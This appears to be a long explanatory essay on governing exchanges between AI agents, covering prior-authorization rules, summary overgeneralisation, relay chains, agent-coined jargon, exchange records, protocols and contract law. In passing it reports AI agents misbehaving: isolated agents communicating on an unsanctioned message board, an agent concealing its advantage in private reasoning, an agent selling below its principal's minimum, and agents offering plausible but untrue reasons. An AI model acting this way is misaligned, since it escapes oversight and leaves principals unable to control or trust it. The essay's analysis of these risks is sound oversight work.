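Many American rules let AI approve a coverage request but not deny one on its own. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes several. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and insurers can't base decisions on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make such a denial. California's SB 1120 also reserves these denials for clinicians, and the state requires insurers to check their AI tools' accuracy periodically. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas among the states that bar denials made by AI alone.

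The state laws probably don't apply to many employer health plans. Most Americans who get insurance through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, and a federal law exempts private employers' plans of this kind from most state insurance rules. KFF expects that exemption to cover state laws on AI in claims review.

Even where a rule applies, the clinician might simply confirm what the software has prepared. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary can give reviewers a fixed idea of the right answer before they read the file, and that insurers may press them to follow the tool's recommendation. Critics of WISeR make the same objection, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Mello and colleagues therefore recommend that a clinician assess complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. An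 insurer could measure the effect by removing the summary from a random half of its files and comparing denial rates.

### Several AI opinions on one case

Doctors and patients who consult several AI systems also have to decide what to do when the answers differ. Chen and colleagues' tests give some idea of how often that could happen, although they cover insurance reviews, not diagnosis, and the agents in them worked alone. Each agent reviewed the same 25 cases three times. These counts follow from the published percentages:

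| Model | Passed all three times | Passed once or twice | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 5 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each passed some reviews and failed others on nine of the 25 cases, so two hospitals using the same model could get different results for the same patient. Opus 4.6 was much more consistent, but it consistently failed more cases than it consistently passed. Taking the majority result of three reviews would hardly have helped. GPT-5.5 passed at least two of its three reviews on nine cases, or 36 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of its single reviews. An agent had to complete the paperwork correctly to pass, so some of the failed reviews may have reached the right decision. Newer models may do better.

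The scores also depended on which AI model judged the agents' work. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Claude judge with GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6's overall score fell from 28.0 to 21.8 per cent while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9, reducing Opus 4.6's lead from about seven percentage points to about one.

Their analysis of failures across all the tasks suggests how a clinician could deal with conflicting advice. In 13 per cent of failures, the agent broke a policy, usually by misreading its text. In 35 per cent, it made an error of medical or procedural judgment, often by applying the right rule wrongly to the patient. If each system quotes the rule it used and the evidence from the patient's record, the clinician can settle a misreading by checking the text. To settle an error of judgment, the clinician has to make their own judgment about the patient, and it would help to write that down before reading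 either system's recommendation.

### Contracts between lawyers' agents

When lawyers use AI to negotiate a contract, mistakes may be harder to find and to correct:

| Setting | Is there a right answer? | Who bears the cost of an error? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Often, because the insurer has written criteria | The patient after a wrong denial, and whoever funds the plan after a wrong approval | The patient or doctor, first to the insurer and often then to an outside reviewer |
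| Clinical opinion | Usually, but it may become clear only later | The patient | Nobody, though the patient can seek another opinion |
| Contract | For what a clause costs, but not for how to divide the gains | The client | Nobody, if the client has simply made a bad bargain |

Suppose a supplier's agent offers $10,000 off a $200,000 contract if the buyer agrees to cap the supplier's liability for any loss it causes at $100,000 instead of $1 million. If the supplier caused a $1 million loss, the buyer would recover $900,000 less than under the original clause. If we consider only losses of that size, the discount is worth taking when the chance of one is below about 1.1 per cent (10,000 / 900,000). The buyer's agent probably doesn't know that chance, and an agent that considers only price would accept immediately.

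The supply-contract experiments by Liang and Xu are a partial guide. Their agents exchanged offers directly, but no lawyers took part, and the results are mainly financial: whether a deal created value, how the agents divided it and whether either side lost money. When models from two companies swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the split changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. Limiting the agents to numbers, with no accompanying text, also changed the split, in a direction that depended on the company. A client's result can therefore depend on whether the agents are allowed to explain their offers.

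None of this shows whether an agent would notice a costly liability clause. Lawyers could test this by estimating what each clause would cost the client, without knowing whether a person or an agent negotiated it. A lawyer who pastes the other side's draft into an AI tool and emails back the changes has a chance to notice a costly clause. If the agents exchange drafts directly, the client's agent should stop before accepting and list each protection it gave up and what it got in return.

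## Can people follow what the agents say to each other?

An agent may list the protections it gave up in a contract, but its client can't check the list without messages that a person can read and a record of how the agents reached their bargain. North's head of research has the same problem. Her assistant may have changed her meaning when it wrote to South, the two assistants may have used terms she doesn't know, and the stored messages may not show why they settled on one wording.

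### Summaries that claim more than the research

An assistant has to summarise a trial to report on it, and AI summaries of research often claim more than the research did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most summarised one of 200 abstracts, half of them from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of the ones studied, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation.

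For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's description of the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. This table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one:

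| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made five of these six models overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. Their abstract understates the effect by reporting that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy". The 26 per cent figure comes from DeepSeek's answers to the plain request. With the accuracy request, the range was 60 to 73 per cent, after subtracting the source abstracts that were already broad. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

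The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, which is a smaller difference than five times as many summaries having one. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for instance, about 68 per cent of the AI summaries would.

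A broad conclusion isn't necessarily false, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported it. They recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts contained, so the test may have been too small to confirm a difference. All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. Most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, so there is little reason to assume the problem has gone away.

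One possible cause is how models read. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted general statements about research differently from scientists, and warns that models may read them more broadly than intended. A model that reads "the drug reduces relapse" as a claim about all patients will probably summarise it that way too.

### Chains of summaries

Errors can build up when each agent works from the previous agent's text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. In the version after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding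 with a rock, and there had been an explosion. Texts changed much less when they were translated through French. Few real messages go through 100 rounds of translation, but the error about who was fined had appeared by the tenth.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested something closer to what intermediaries do. They gave an agent running on Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. That agent did the same, and so on for 100 steps. An average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names of people and places tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase, tended to be lost.

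In another of their tests, texts that started with different degrees of certainty moved towards the same moderate confidence as they were relayed, so tentative claims ended up sounding firmer. People rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts in them less well. A reader at the end of a chain therefore can't tell from the style that the content has changed.

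Such losses aren't inevitable. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told each agent to pass on a complete set of 12 facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. After six relays, a strong model had kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in each of the five message formats. It kept every fact when told to convey them all and copy names and numbers exactly. A much smaller model kept only 61 to 82 per cent.

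Much of this contrast probably comes from the instructions, since Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents had to choose what was important and Zeng's had to pass on everything. Zeng's chains were also far shorter. But Zeng's test used only facts that a model can copy word for word. It included no tentative findings, which are what a laboratory most needs its assistant to preserve.

Agents that copy a message carefully also copy its mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one partway through some of the small model's chains. The wrong name reached the end of 83 to 100 per cent of these chains, depending on the format. No later agent could have corrected it, because nothing else in the message contradicted it.

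*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in chains where agents had to work something out and pass on what they learned. Most of the loss of knowledge came from summarising earlier summaries, and it went away when agents wrote each summary from the original record. North's assistant should therefore write every report from the trial data and the actual messages rather than from its own last report.

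An assistant also has to pass on how sure its principal is. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated a system that interviews a sender, stores the answers and responds to the recipient's questions. The system lost or distorted information at each stage, and it presented facts, inferences and guesses with equal confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the receiving agent then gets a polished answer without the doubts that should have prompted a check.

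Adding a probability to a message helps only if it stays attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a handover can preserve the number but lose track of what it refers to. For example, an 80 per cent chance that the drug helps patients like North's could be passed on as an 80 per cent chance that it helps everyone.

### One sentence, three relays

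Suppose that North's finding passes through three agents on its way to the health agency. This table shows how it could change:

| Version | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In our trial of 200 recovered patients, 20 per cent relapsed on the drug and 35 per cent on a placebo, so it may reduce relapse in patients like these. | |
| First relay | In one trial, fewer recovered patients relapsed on the drug, so it may reduce relapse. | The size of the trial, both percentages and "patients like these" |
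| Second relay | A trial suggests that the drug reduces relapse. | The kind of patient and "may" |
| Third relay | The drug reduces relapse. | The trial and all remaining doubt |

Each version is a passable summary of the one before. South's "our trial found no clear reduction in relapse" goes through the same process and becomes "the drug does not reduce relapse". The agency now has two contradictory sentences, although the original statements were compatible. North and South reported results from different groups of patients, and each could accept every figure in the other's trial.

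This disagreement comes from wording. "Reduces relapse" began as shorthand for a result in North's trial, and the agency reads it as a claim about patients in general. The laboratories may also disagree about whether the drug works, but no one can tell from these two sentences. An official who read each laboratory's original sentence would see the problem immediately, so the assistants should attach that sentence to every later version.

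### Shared conventions and private jargon

Even a message that keeps its meaning is of little use to a principal who can't read it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025) that agents can settle on a common vocabulary without anyone planning it. In their naming game, two agents paired at random from a larger group each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each then saw the other's choice. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no indication that it belonged to a group.

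Over many rounds, whole groups still settled on one name. A group could favour a particular name even when its agents had shown no preference individually, and a small minority that stuck to a different name could sometimes get the rest to switch. However, the agents had a direct incentive to match, and they chose from a fixed list that any observer could read.

In a study published in September 2026 by the New York company Emergence, AI agents coined their own expressions, though nobody had told them to invent a language. Emergence put ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds, where they managed resources, built tools, talked and voted. Seven of the worlds each ran on a single developer's model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mix. Most of the worlds ran for 16 days, a deliberately long period. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) had argued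 in *Emergence World*, which describes an earlier version of the platform, that tests lasting minutes or hours don't suit systems that will work for weeks or months.

One Claude agent wrote about a paper that had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time. The agents used "cold hands" to mean independent reviewers. Experts consulted by the Guardian said the sentence probably means that three reviews had made the paper more accurate. Antena 3's *„Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil”* relays the Guardian's report.

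La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean the confirmed absence of a signal, which they treated as evidence in itself. In the mixed world, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a disagreement. A person who didn't know these terms could read the whole conversation and miss how the agents resolved an argument.

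News reports give different figures for how much of the conversation was unreadable. The Insider's reporters read Emergence's full report, and their article, *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, gives 40 per cent of messages in the Gemini world, 35 per cent in the OpenAI world and 30 per cent in the Claude world. La Nación gives nearly 55 per cent, 50 per cent and over 40 per cent for the same worlds. It describes its figures as levels the worlds climbed to, so they may be peaks, while The Insider's may be averages.

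Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that up to half of the messages became unintelligible to humans. But as The Insider explains, Emergence had other language models judge whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. That figure therefore doesn't measure how often people tried and failed to understand a message. Emergence could check it by asking people to explain a random sample of the messages.

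A conversation can be easy to follow even when agents coin their own phrases. Mistral's agents repeated "ledger remembers who", a reminder that past actions stay on record, nearly 5,000 times, but fewer than 5 per cent of their messages were opaque for almost the whole run, according to La Nación. Shared jargon also doesn't prove that agents are hiding something. Emergence's report makes that point, according to The Insider, though La Nación's headline says that the agents invented a language to keep humans out. Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London, compared the messages partly to professional jargon, which outsiders don't understand.

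North's and South's assistants would probably exchange too few messages to develop much jargon, but a buyer's and a supplier's agents might if they dealt with each other every day for months. Their principals could occasionally show a few messages to an outsider and ask what the agents had agreed. If the outsider can't tell, the agents should restate the agreement in ordinary words before anyone approves it. The principals should also keep the original messages, because the restatement is another summary.

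### When models exchange internal states

People would lose even this chance to read along if models stopped using words. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and researchers have built systems in which one model passes some of these numbers straight to another instead of writing a message. This could preserve more information, because the numbers can represent several possibilities at once, while text commits the sender to one wording. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* argues that doubt is lost in a handover unless it is passed on in a form like this. But a person who opened the record would find only numbers and would need another program to translate them, which might leave something out. Zeng points out that the method requires access to the inside of every model involved, which systems built from different companies' models don't provide. It is therefore much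 more likely to spread among agents with one owner than between North and South.

### What an exchange record needs

If either principal later questions the joint statement, someone will have to reconstruct how the assistants arrived at it. The record should contain at least the following:

| What to store | What it could settle between North and South |
|---|---|
| The identity of each agent and its principal | Whether South had authorised this assistant to agree wording |
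| The model version, settings and instructions | Whether an update or a new instruction came before a change of position |
| Every message, unaltered and with its time | Who first proposed "may reduce relapse in some patients" |
| The sources and tool results that each agent used | Whether both assistants relied on the same preprint |
| Each approval, with the exact text approved | Whether a person saw the sentence before it was sent |

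The record should include the exact text of each message, because a person may approve one version and the agent may send another. It should also include a copy of each source an agent cites, or at least the passage it relied on. If North's assistant cites a web page that later changes, a link won't show what the assistant read.

Since each laboratory stores its own part, either could edit its copy after a dispute begins. To make such edits detectable, the assistants can compute a short digital fingerprint of the conversation after each message and exchange it. Changing a word later would produce a different fingerprint. This protects the messages both sides saw, but it can't show that a private entry was true when someone wrote it.

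Notes that agents write for themselves are a poor substitute for the original messages. In the AI Village, an experiment with long-running agents, the agents leave lessons and handover notes for their future selves. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* observes that writing more of these notes doesn't solve the problems that compression causes. One agent, running on GPT-5.4, warned that an out-of-date note misleads everyone who reads it later. If South's assistant noted that "North accepts the wording" and North then withdrew, the note would still look like evidence of an agreement.

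### What an agent identifier adds

A name at the top of a message doesn't prove who sent it. South needs to know that an A2A card belongs to North and that North stands behind the agent it describes. Several researchers have proposed identifiers for this purpose. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests giving an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would be linked to information that others may need, which could include safety certifications or whom to contact if the system malfunctions.

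*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, so that an agent can carry proof of who delegated a task to it and what it may do. North could authorise its assistant to negotiate wording but not to release data. South's assistant could then check that limit and avoid relying on a promise of data that North's assistant had no authority to make.

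Identifiers tied to principals would also help with counting opinions, because people could see when agents that agree have the same owner, as on Moltbook. Two agents with different owners could still have read the same preprint, so the record should also include each agent's sources.

None of this makes an agent honest or accurate. A properly identified assistant can still misreport a trial, and thieves can steal credentials. Permanent identifiers would also make it easier to track everything a person's agents do. A patient who uses one agent to appeal a denial and another to look for a job shouldn't need to give both the same public name. A trusted organisation could instead confirm that each agent has an accountable owner and reveal the owner's identity only in a dispute.

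### What a complete transcript leaves unexplained

Suppose the record shows South's assistant rejecting "the drug reduces relapse" three times and accepting it in its fourth message. A new analysis from North may have persuaded it, or South may have told it to settle. It may have accepted the sentence in exchange for the right to announce the statement. It may also have accepted by chance, and might refuse if the laboratories reran the exchange.

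Readers often can't tell from the messages alone which of these explanations applies. An agent can give in without a matching change in its internal state, as in *Silent Dissent*. In Anthropic's programming contest, the Rust agent mentioned its advantage only in its private reasoning. Storing such reasoning would help, although it may not include everything that influenced the agent's choice. If someone asks the assistant afterwards why it agreed, it may give a plausible reason that isn't the actual cause.

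A better test is to rerun the exchange. The laboratories could restore both assistants to the point just before the fourth message and run that step 20 times with North's new analysis and 20 times without it. If South's assistant accepted the sentence in 18 of the runs with the analysis and three of the runs without it, the analysis clearly mattered. If it accepted in about half the runs either way, chance would be a better explanation. The test works only if the record includes all the input the assistants received and if their developers still offer the same model versions. Even then, the test shows what usually makes the assistant accept, and the original run may have been an exception.

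A transcript also covers only the channel that someone thought to record. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The most informative entries are often ones a principal has good reason to keep private. North's instructions mention an unpublished study, and its data include patient records. The car seller's instructions include her $12,000 minimum, which would weaken her position with the next buyer if it became public. People who expect a rival to read their instructions may also start giving them by telephone, which would leave the open record incomplete.

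Secrecy can harm the other side, though, as hospitals find when insurers hide their criteria. If North could withhold anything it called a trade secret, South might never learn that North's assistant had tried five analyses and reported the most favourable one.

The laboratories can set a different rule for each kind of entry. Both should keep the messages they exchanged. Each can seal its instructions and its assistant's private reasoning, but give the other side a fingerprint of them at the time. If a dispute arises, an arbiter could open the sealed entries, confirm that nobody had changed them and report only what is relevant to the dispute. Most readers need only the trial counts, not the patient records, so the laboratories can have an independent statistician check the counts without moving the records.

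The agency should receive the evidence for every factual claim in the statement, including the analyses that the assistants ran but left out. It doesn't need to know how much each laboratory wanted the first sentence. But if South's assistant accepted "the drug reduces relapse" in return for the announcement, the laboratories should have to disclose that bargain, because doctors would otherwise take the sentence as a finding.

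## How could these exchanges be governed, and who is responsible for the outcome?

A duty to disclose the bargain behind a sentence is useful only if someone can enforce it. The health agency might find this duty in the protocol that carries the assistants' messages, in an agreement between the two laboratories, or in the law. A protocol constrains only the software that follows it, and an agreement binds only the organisations that sign it, so patients and doctors, who have signed nothing, depend on the law.

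### What the protocols leave out

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked the specifications of five protocols for six capabilities that a group of agents would need to make decisions together. They derived the list from parliamentary procedure, research on multi-agent systems and rules for regulated companies. This table shows their results for MCP, A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which IBM developed and later merged into A2A:

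| Capability | What it requires | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Ways to admit and remove participants and give them roles | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation | Structured claims, challenges and replies | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Rounds, a quorum and a way to combine preferences | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent preservation | Minority positions that stay in the final decision | Absent | Absent | Absent |
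| Human escalation | Conditions that send a decision to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit and replay | A log that exposes tampering and lets others reconstruct the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent |

None of the five protocols scored more than two out of 12, with one point given for partial support and two for full support. A2A gets partial credit for membership because an agent announces itself with a card, but the protocol has no way to admit agents to a particular group or remove them. ACP labels messages as proposals, acceptances, rejections and counter-proposals, much as older agent languages did. These labels let two sides bargain, but they don't give a larger group a way to work through an argument.

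South's assistant can still object over A2A in ordinary text. But North's software can't recognise the text as a formal objection, so it won't keep the task open until someone answers or copy the objection into the final document. Kang and Diponegoro sketch separate message types for this. An agent would use one to demand evidence for a numbered claim, and another to store its dissent and reasons in the record of the decision.

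The gap is a little narrower than the table suggests. MCP lets a tool pause to ask the user a question, and A2A has an "input required" state. Kang and Diponegoro don't count either as human escalation, because neither specification defines when a decision must go to a person. Developers must define that themselves. The analysis also predates MCP's July 2026 specification.

Voting would do little to help two laboratories settle a disagreement. With one vote each, they could only agree or tie, and with one vote per agent, the laboratory that ran more agents would win. It would help them more to record dissent and have a sensible rule for when to escalate.

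The trigger in Kang and Diponegoro's example sends a decision to a vice-president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. It would have failed in the dispute over the preprint, where North's assistant gave the drug a 0.84 probability of working and South's gave it 0.73. The average is 0.785, so nobody would escalate the decision, even if the agency needed 0.80 to recommend the drug. The trigger would also miss cases where the agents are all confident because they share a mistake. A better trigger would be the earlier test of whether the agents' answers lead to different decisions.

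Developers could add such messages through A2A's extension mechanism, which allows new message types and new states for a task. When Kang and Diponegoro checked, A2A had four official example extensions, none of them about governance. They estimate that the gap could narrow significantly within six to twelve months. Even then, an extension would help North and South only if both of their assistants supported it.

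### How two agents can keep their own rules and break a shared one

Better messages wouldn't reveal every problem, because two agents can each follow their own rules and still break a rule together. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential knowledge apart from its traders' work. The advisory agent reads files about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task, both of which it is allowed to do. The trading agent's answer contains information related to the deal, so the advisory agent now holds material from both the advisory and trading sides, even though neither agent broke its own rules.

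The same thing could happen to the laboratories. Suppose one clinic treated patients in both trials. The agency forbids publishing a count below five for a single clinic, because readers might identify the patients. South's assistant, which has the clinic's total, writes that nine patients there relapsed across both trials. North's assistant writes that six of North's patients there relapsed. Both figures are allowed, but anyone can subtract six from nine and learn that three of South's patients there relapsed.

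Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each step against everything that came before it:

chance of a violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation)

Before an agent takes a step, software would check it against the steps so far, then allow it, block it or ask a person. Ordinary access control ignores earlier steps, so if an agent may read a database and send email, access control can't stop it from emailing what it has just read. Written instructions make this less likely but can't prevent it. In the clinic example, the software would compare North's figure with those already shared and find that combining it with one of them reveals a third.

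The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It also assumes that one organisation can see both agents' steps, as a bank can, but North can't watch what South's assistant does. The laboratories could instead send all clinic-level figures to the agency, which would check them together before anyone published them.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) distinguishes making a violation impossible from detecting and punishing it afterwards. Only some rules need the first. The laboratories can't take back a patient's identity once it is public, so their software should block such a release. They can correct a badly worded sentence, so it may be enough to check a sample later.

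### What organisations can settle in advance

The laboratories could write rules like these into an agreement. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published on 10 August, set out what such an agreement might contain. They sort agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them:

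| Tier | Who sets common rules | What trust rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It deployed every agent itself | A company's own team of agents |
| Federated governance | The participants together, or a platform whose terms they accept | The shared terms and systems | Rival sellers' agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environment | Nobody, though some participants may adopt the same standards | Verification, or nothing | An agent that meets a stranger's agent on the public internet |

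An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are. North and South know each other, but no common rules bind their assistants, so by this definition they are in an open environment. Reid and colleagues advise organisations there to assume that any other agent may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative. If the laboratories signed an agreement, they would move into the federated tier, where they could rely on each other a little more.

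According to Reid and colleagues, such an agreement covers the participants' obligations, how each side sets up its agent, how disputes are resolved and how liability is divided. The laboratories could require both assistants to state the limits of their authority, and could disclose which model each one runs on, since two copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake. They could also define "reduces relapse" before anyone uses it in a draft. Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the agents together, because agents that behave well alone may not behave well together. North and South could test their assistants on two old trials whose combined result everybody accepts.

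For disputes, the agreement would name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and give each side some time to cancel. Reid and colleagues illustrate why the time to cancel matters with a company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on computer hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing. Both agents could also have restated the terms and waited for a set period, so that either principal could step in.

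Liability is easiest to divide by role. Each laboratory could be liable for the figures it supplied, and both could be equally liable for every sentence they approved together. If North's count of 20 relapses were wrong, North would pay for the correction. If both had approved "the drug reduces relapse" without naming the patients studied, they would share the cost. Nobody would have to work out which of 40 messages had caused the error. However, this division wouldn't limit a claim by a patient who took the drug because of the statement, since the patient never agreed to it.

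Both laboratories already know their results, which makes it harder for them to agree on fair terms. Ghoroghi draws on an argument from political economy that people who disagree about outcomes may still agree on rules if they don't yet know whom the rules will favour. The agency could have set the terms when it first asked for the trials, before either laboratory knew whether a rule about the larger effect would help it.

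Reid and colleagues offer their list as options and don't test whether any of them works. In consultations with companies, they also found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another, even internally, so organisations have little experience to draw on.

### Settle, record or escalate

The agreement should also say what the assistants do when they disagree. A workable set of rules for North and South might look like this:

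| Disagreement | What the assistants do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "20 per cent" or "20%" | Apply a fixed rule | Either would do |
| The number of relapses in a trial | Check the trial's table | The table has the answer |
| The weight of the preprint, when the agency needs a probability of 0.70 | Record the dissent | 0.84 and 0.73 lead to the same recommendation |
| The weight of the preprint, when the agency needs 0.80 | Escalate to a statistician | The two figures lead to different recommendations |
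| Whose finding comes first | Escalate, unless both principals have approved a rule for choosing | No evidence can settle it |
| A request for patient records | Escalate before replying | Nobody can undo the release |

A recorded dissent should be short and specific. South might write that its laboratory gives the preprint half the weight that North does because of a flaw in the study's design, and that this lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.73. The agency should refuse any version of the statement that omits the dissent, since a later summary could easily drop it.

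South could misuse this rule by attaching objections to every sentence it dislikes. The agreement could prevent this by requiring each objection to name the disputed claim, the reason for doubting it and the evidence that would lead South to withdraw the objection. A general statement such as "South has reservations" would not meet this requirement.

Escalation needs a deadline and a default outcome, because the two heads of research may disagree as their assistants did, or may not answer. If the default is to publish nothing, a laboratory that doesn't want to publish can get its way by not replying. If the default is for the agency to publish both trials' results side by side with no joint conclusion, neither laboratory would gain as much by stalling.

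### Approving every message or only the exceptions

The simplest safeguard is for a person to approve every message. Suppose each assistant sends 20 messages before the text is final, and checking one takes three minutes. The checking would take each laboratory an hour, which is very little for a public statement about a drug. But a company whose agents conducted 200 such negotiations a week would need 200 hours of checking, or five full-time employees.

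Under approval by exception, a person sees only the messages that meet a condition set beforehand. If that were one message in 20, and a careful check took ten minutes, the company would need about 33 hours a week. The saving has a cost, because some of the messages that nobody reads will contain errors. A check pays for itself if the error would cost more than this:

cost of the check / (chance of a serious error × chance that the reviewer catches it)

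If a check costs $3, one message in 1,000 contains a serious error and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those errors, checking saves money only when a serious error would cause an average loss of more than $3,750. A message that accepts a cap on a supplier's liability might cause a loss that large, but one about punctuation won't.

Requiring people to approve everything also makes each check less reliable. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face constant requests start to trust the software and approve by reflex. Important messages would then get as little attention as trivial ones. If the chance of catching an error fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the threshold in the example would rise to $15,000.

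Kaptein and colleagues add that approval can come too late, because the steps leading up to a request may already have broken a rule. An agent can also reach the request through steps that each look harmless. In the clinic example, a reviewer at North who saw only the figure of six would have had no reason to object.

Approval by exception needs fixed conditions for when an agent must ask a person, because an agent left to decide may never ask, as in Chen and colleagues' insurance simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many they catch. An organisation should also read a random sample of the messages that didn't trigger a check, to find out what its conditions miss.

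I would have North and South approve every message, because patients may act on their joint statement. For a company's routine purchases, it makes more sense for people to approve only the exceptions, as long as a person still confirms any new obligation and the final terms.

### Contracts made by software

A deal may be binding even if nobody approves it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 act adopted by every state except New York, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The drafters' comments treat the program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to deal with that.

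In the used car example, the seller's agent accepted $11,500 although she had told it to accept no less than $12,000. She couldn't escape the sale just by showing that she never approved it. UETA lets an individual undo her own error when she deals with someone else's program, for instance if she orders 100 items instead of 10 and the program gives her no chance to correct it. But the seller made no such error, and UETA leaves other kinds to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

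The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, deals more directly with surprising behaviour. It is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action counts as that of the person who used the system to take it. But the other party can't rely on the action if that person couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

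The car seller might benefit from this exception, because her agent had already told the buyer that $12,000 was the lowest price she would take. The buyer could reply that sellers often go below a stated minimum. The company that bought the hardware would have a weaker case, since the supplier had no way to know that the spending limit had fallen to $10,000.

A principal is safer if the other side knows the limits of her agent's authority, but a seller who tells a buyer her minimum price weakens her bargaining position. She could instead announce at the start that no sale is final until she confirms it, which reveals nothing about the price she would accept.

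These rules decide whether someone is bound by a contract, not whether its terms are sensible. It is also unclear whether an agreement to publish a joint scientific statement is a contract. North and South could avoid that dispute by saying in their written agreement which of their assistants' commitments are binding.

### Who answers for a false statement

An agent can also cause harm by getting a fact wrong. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. He bought full-price tickets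 and applied afterwards, and the airline refused him the reduction.

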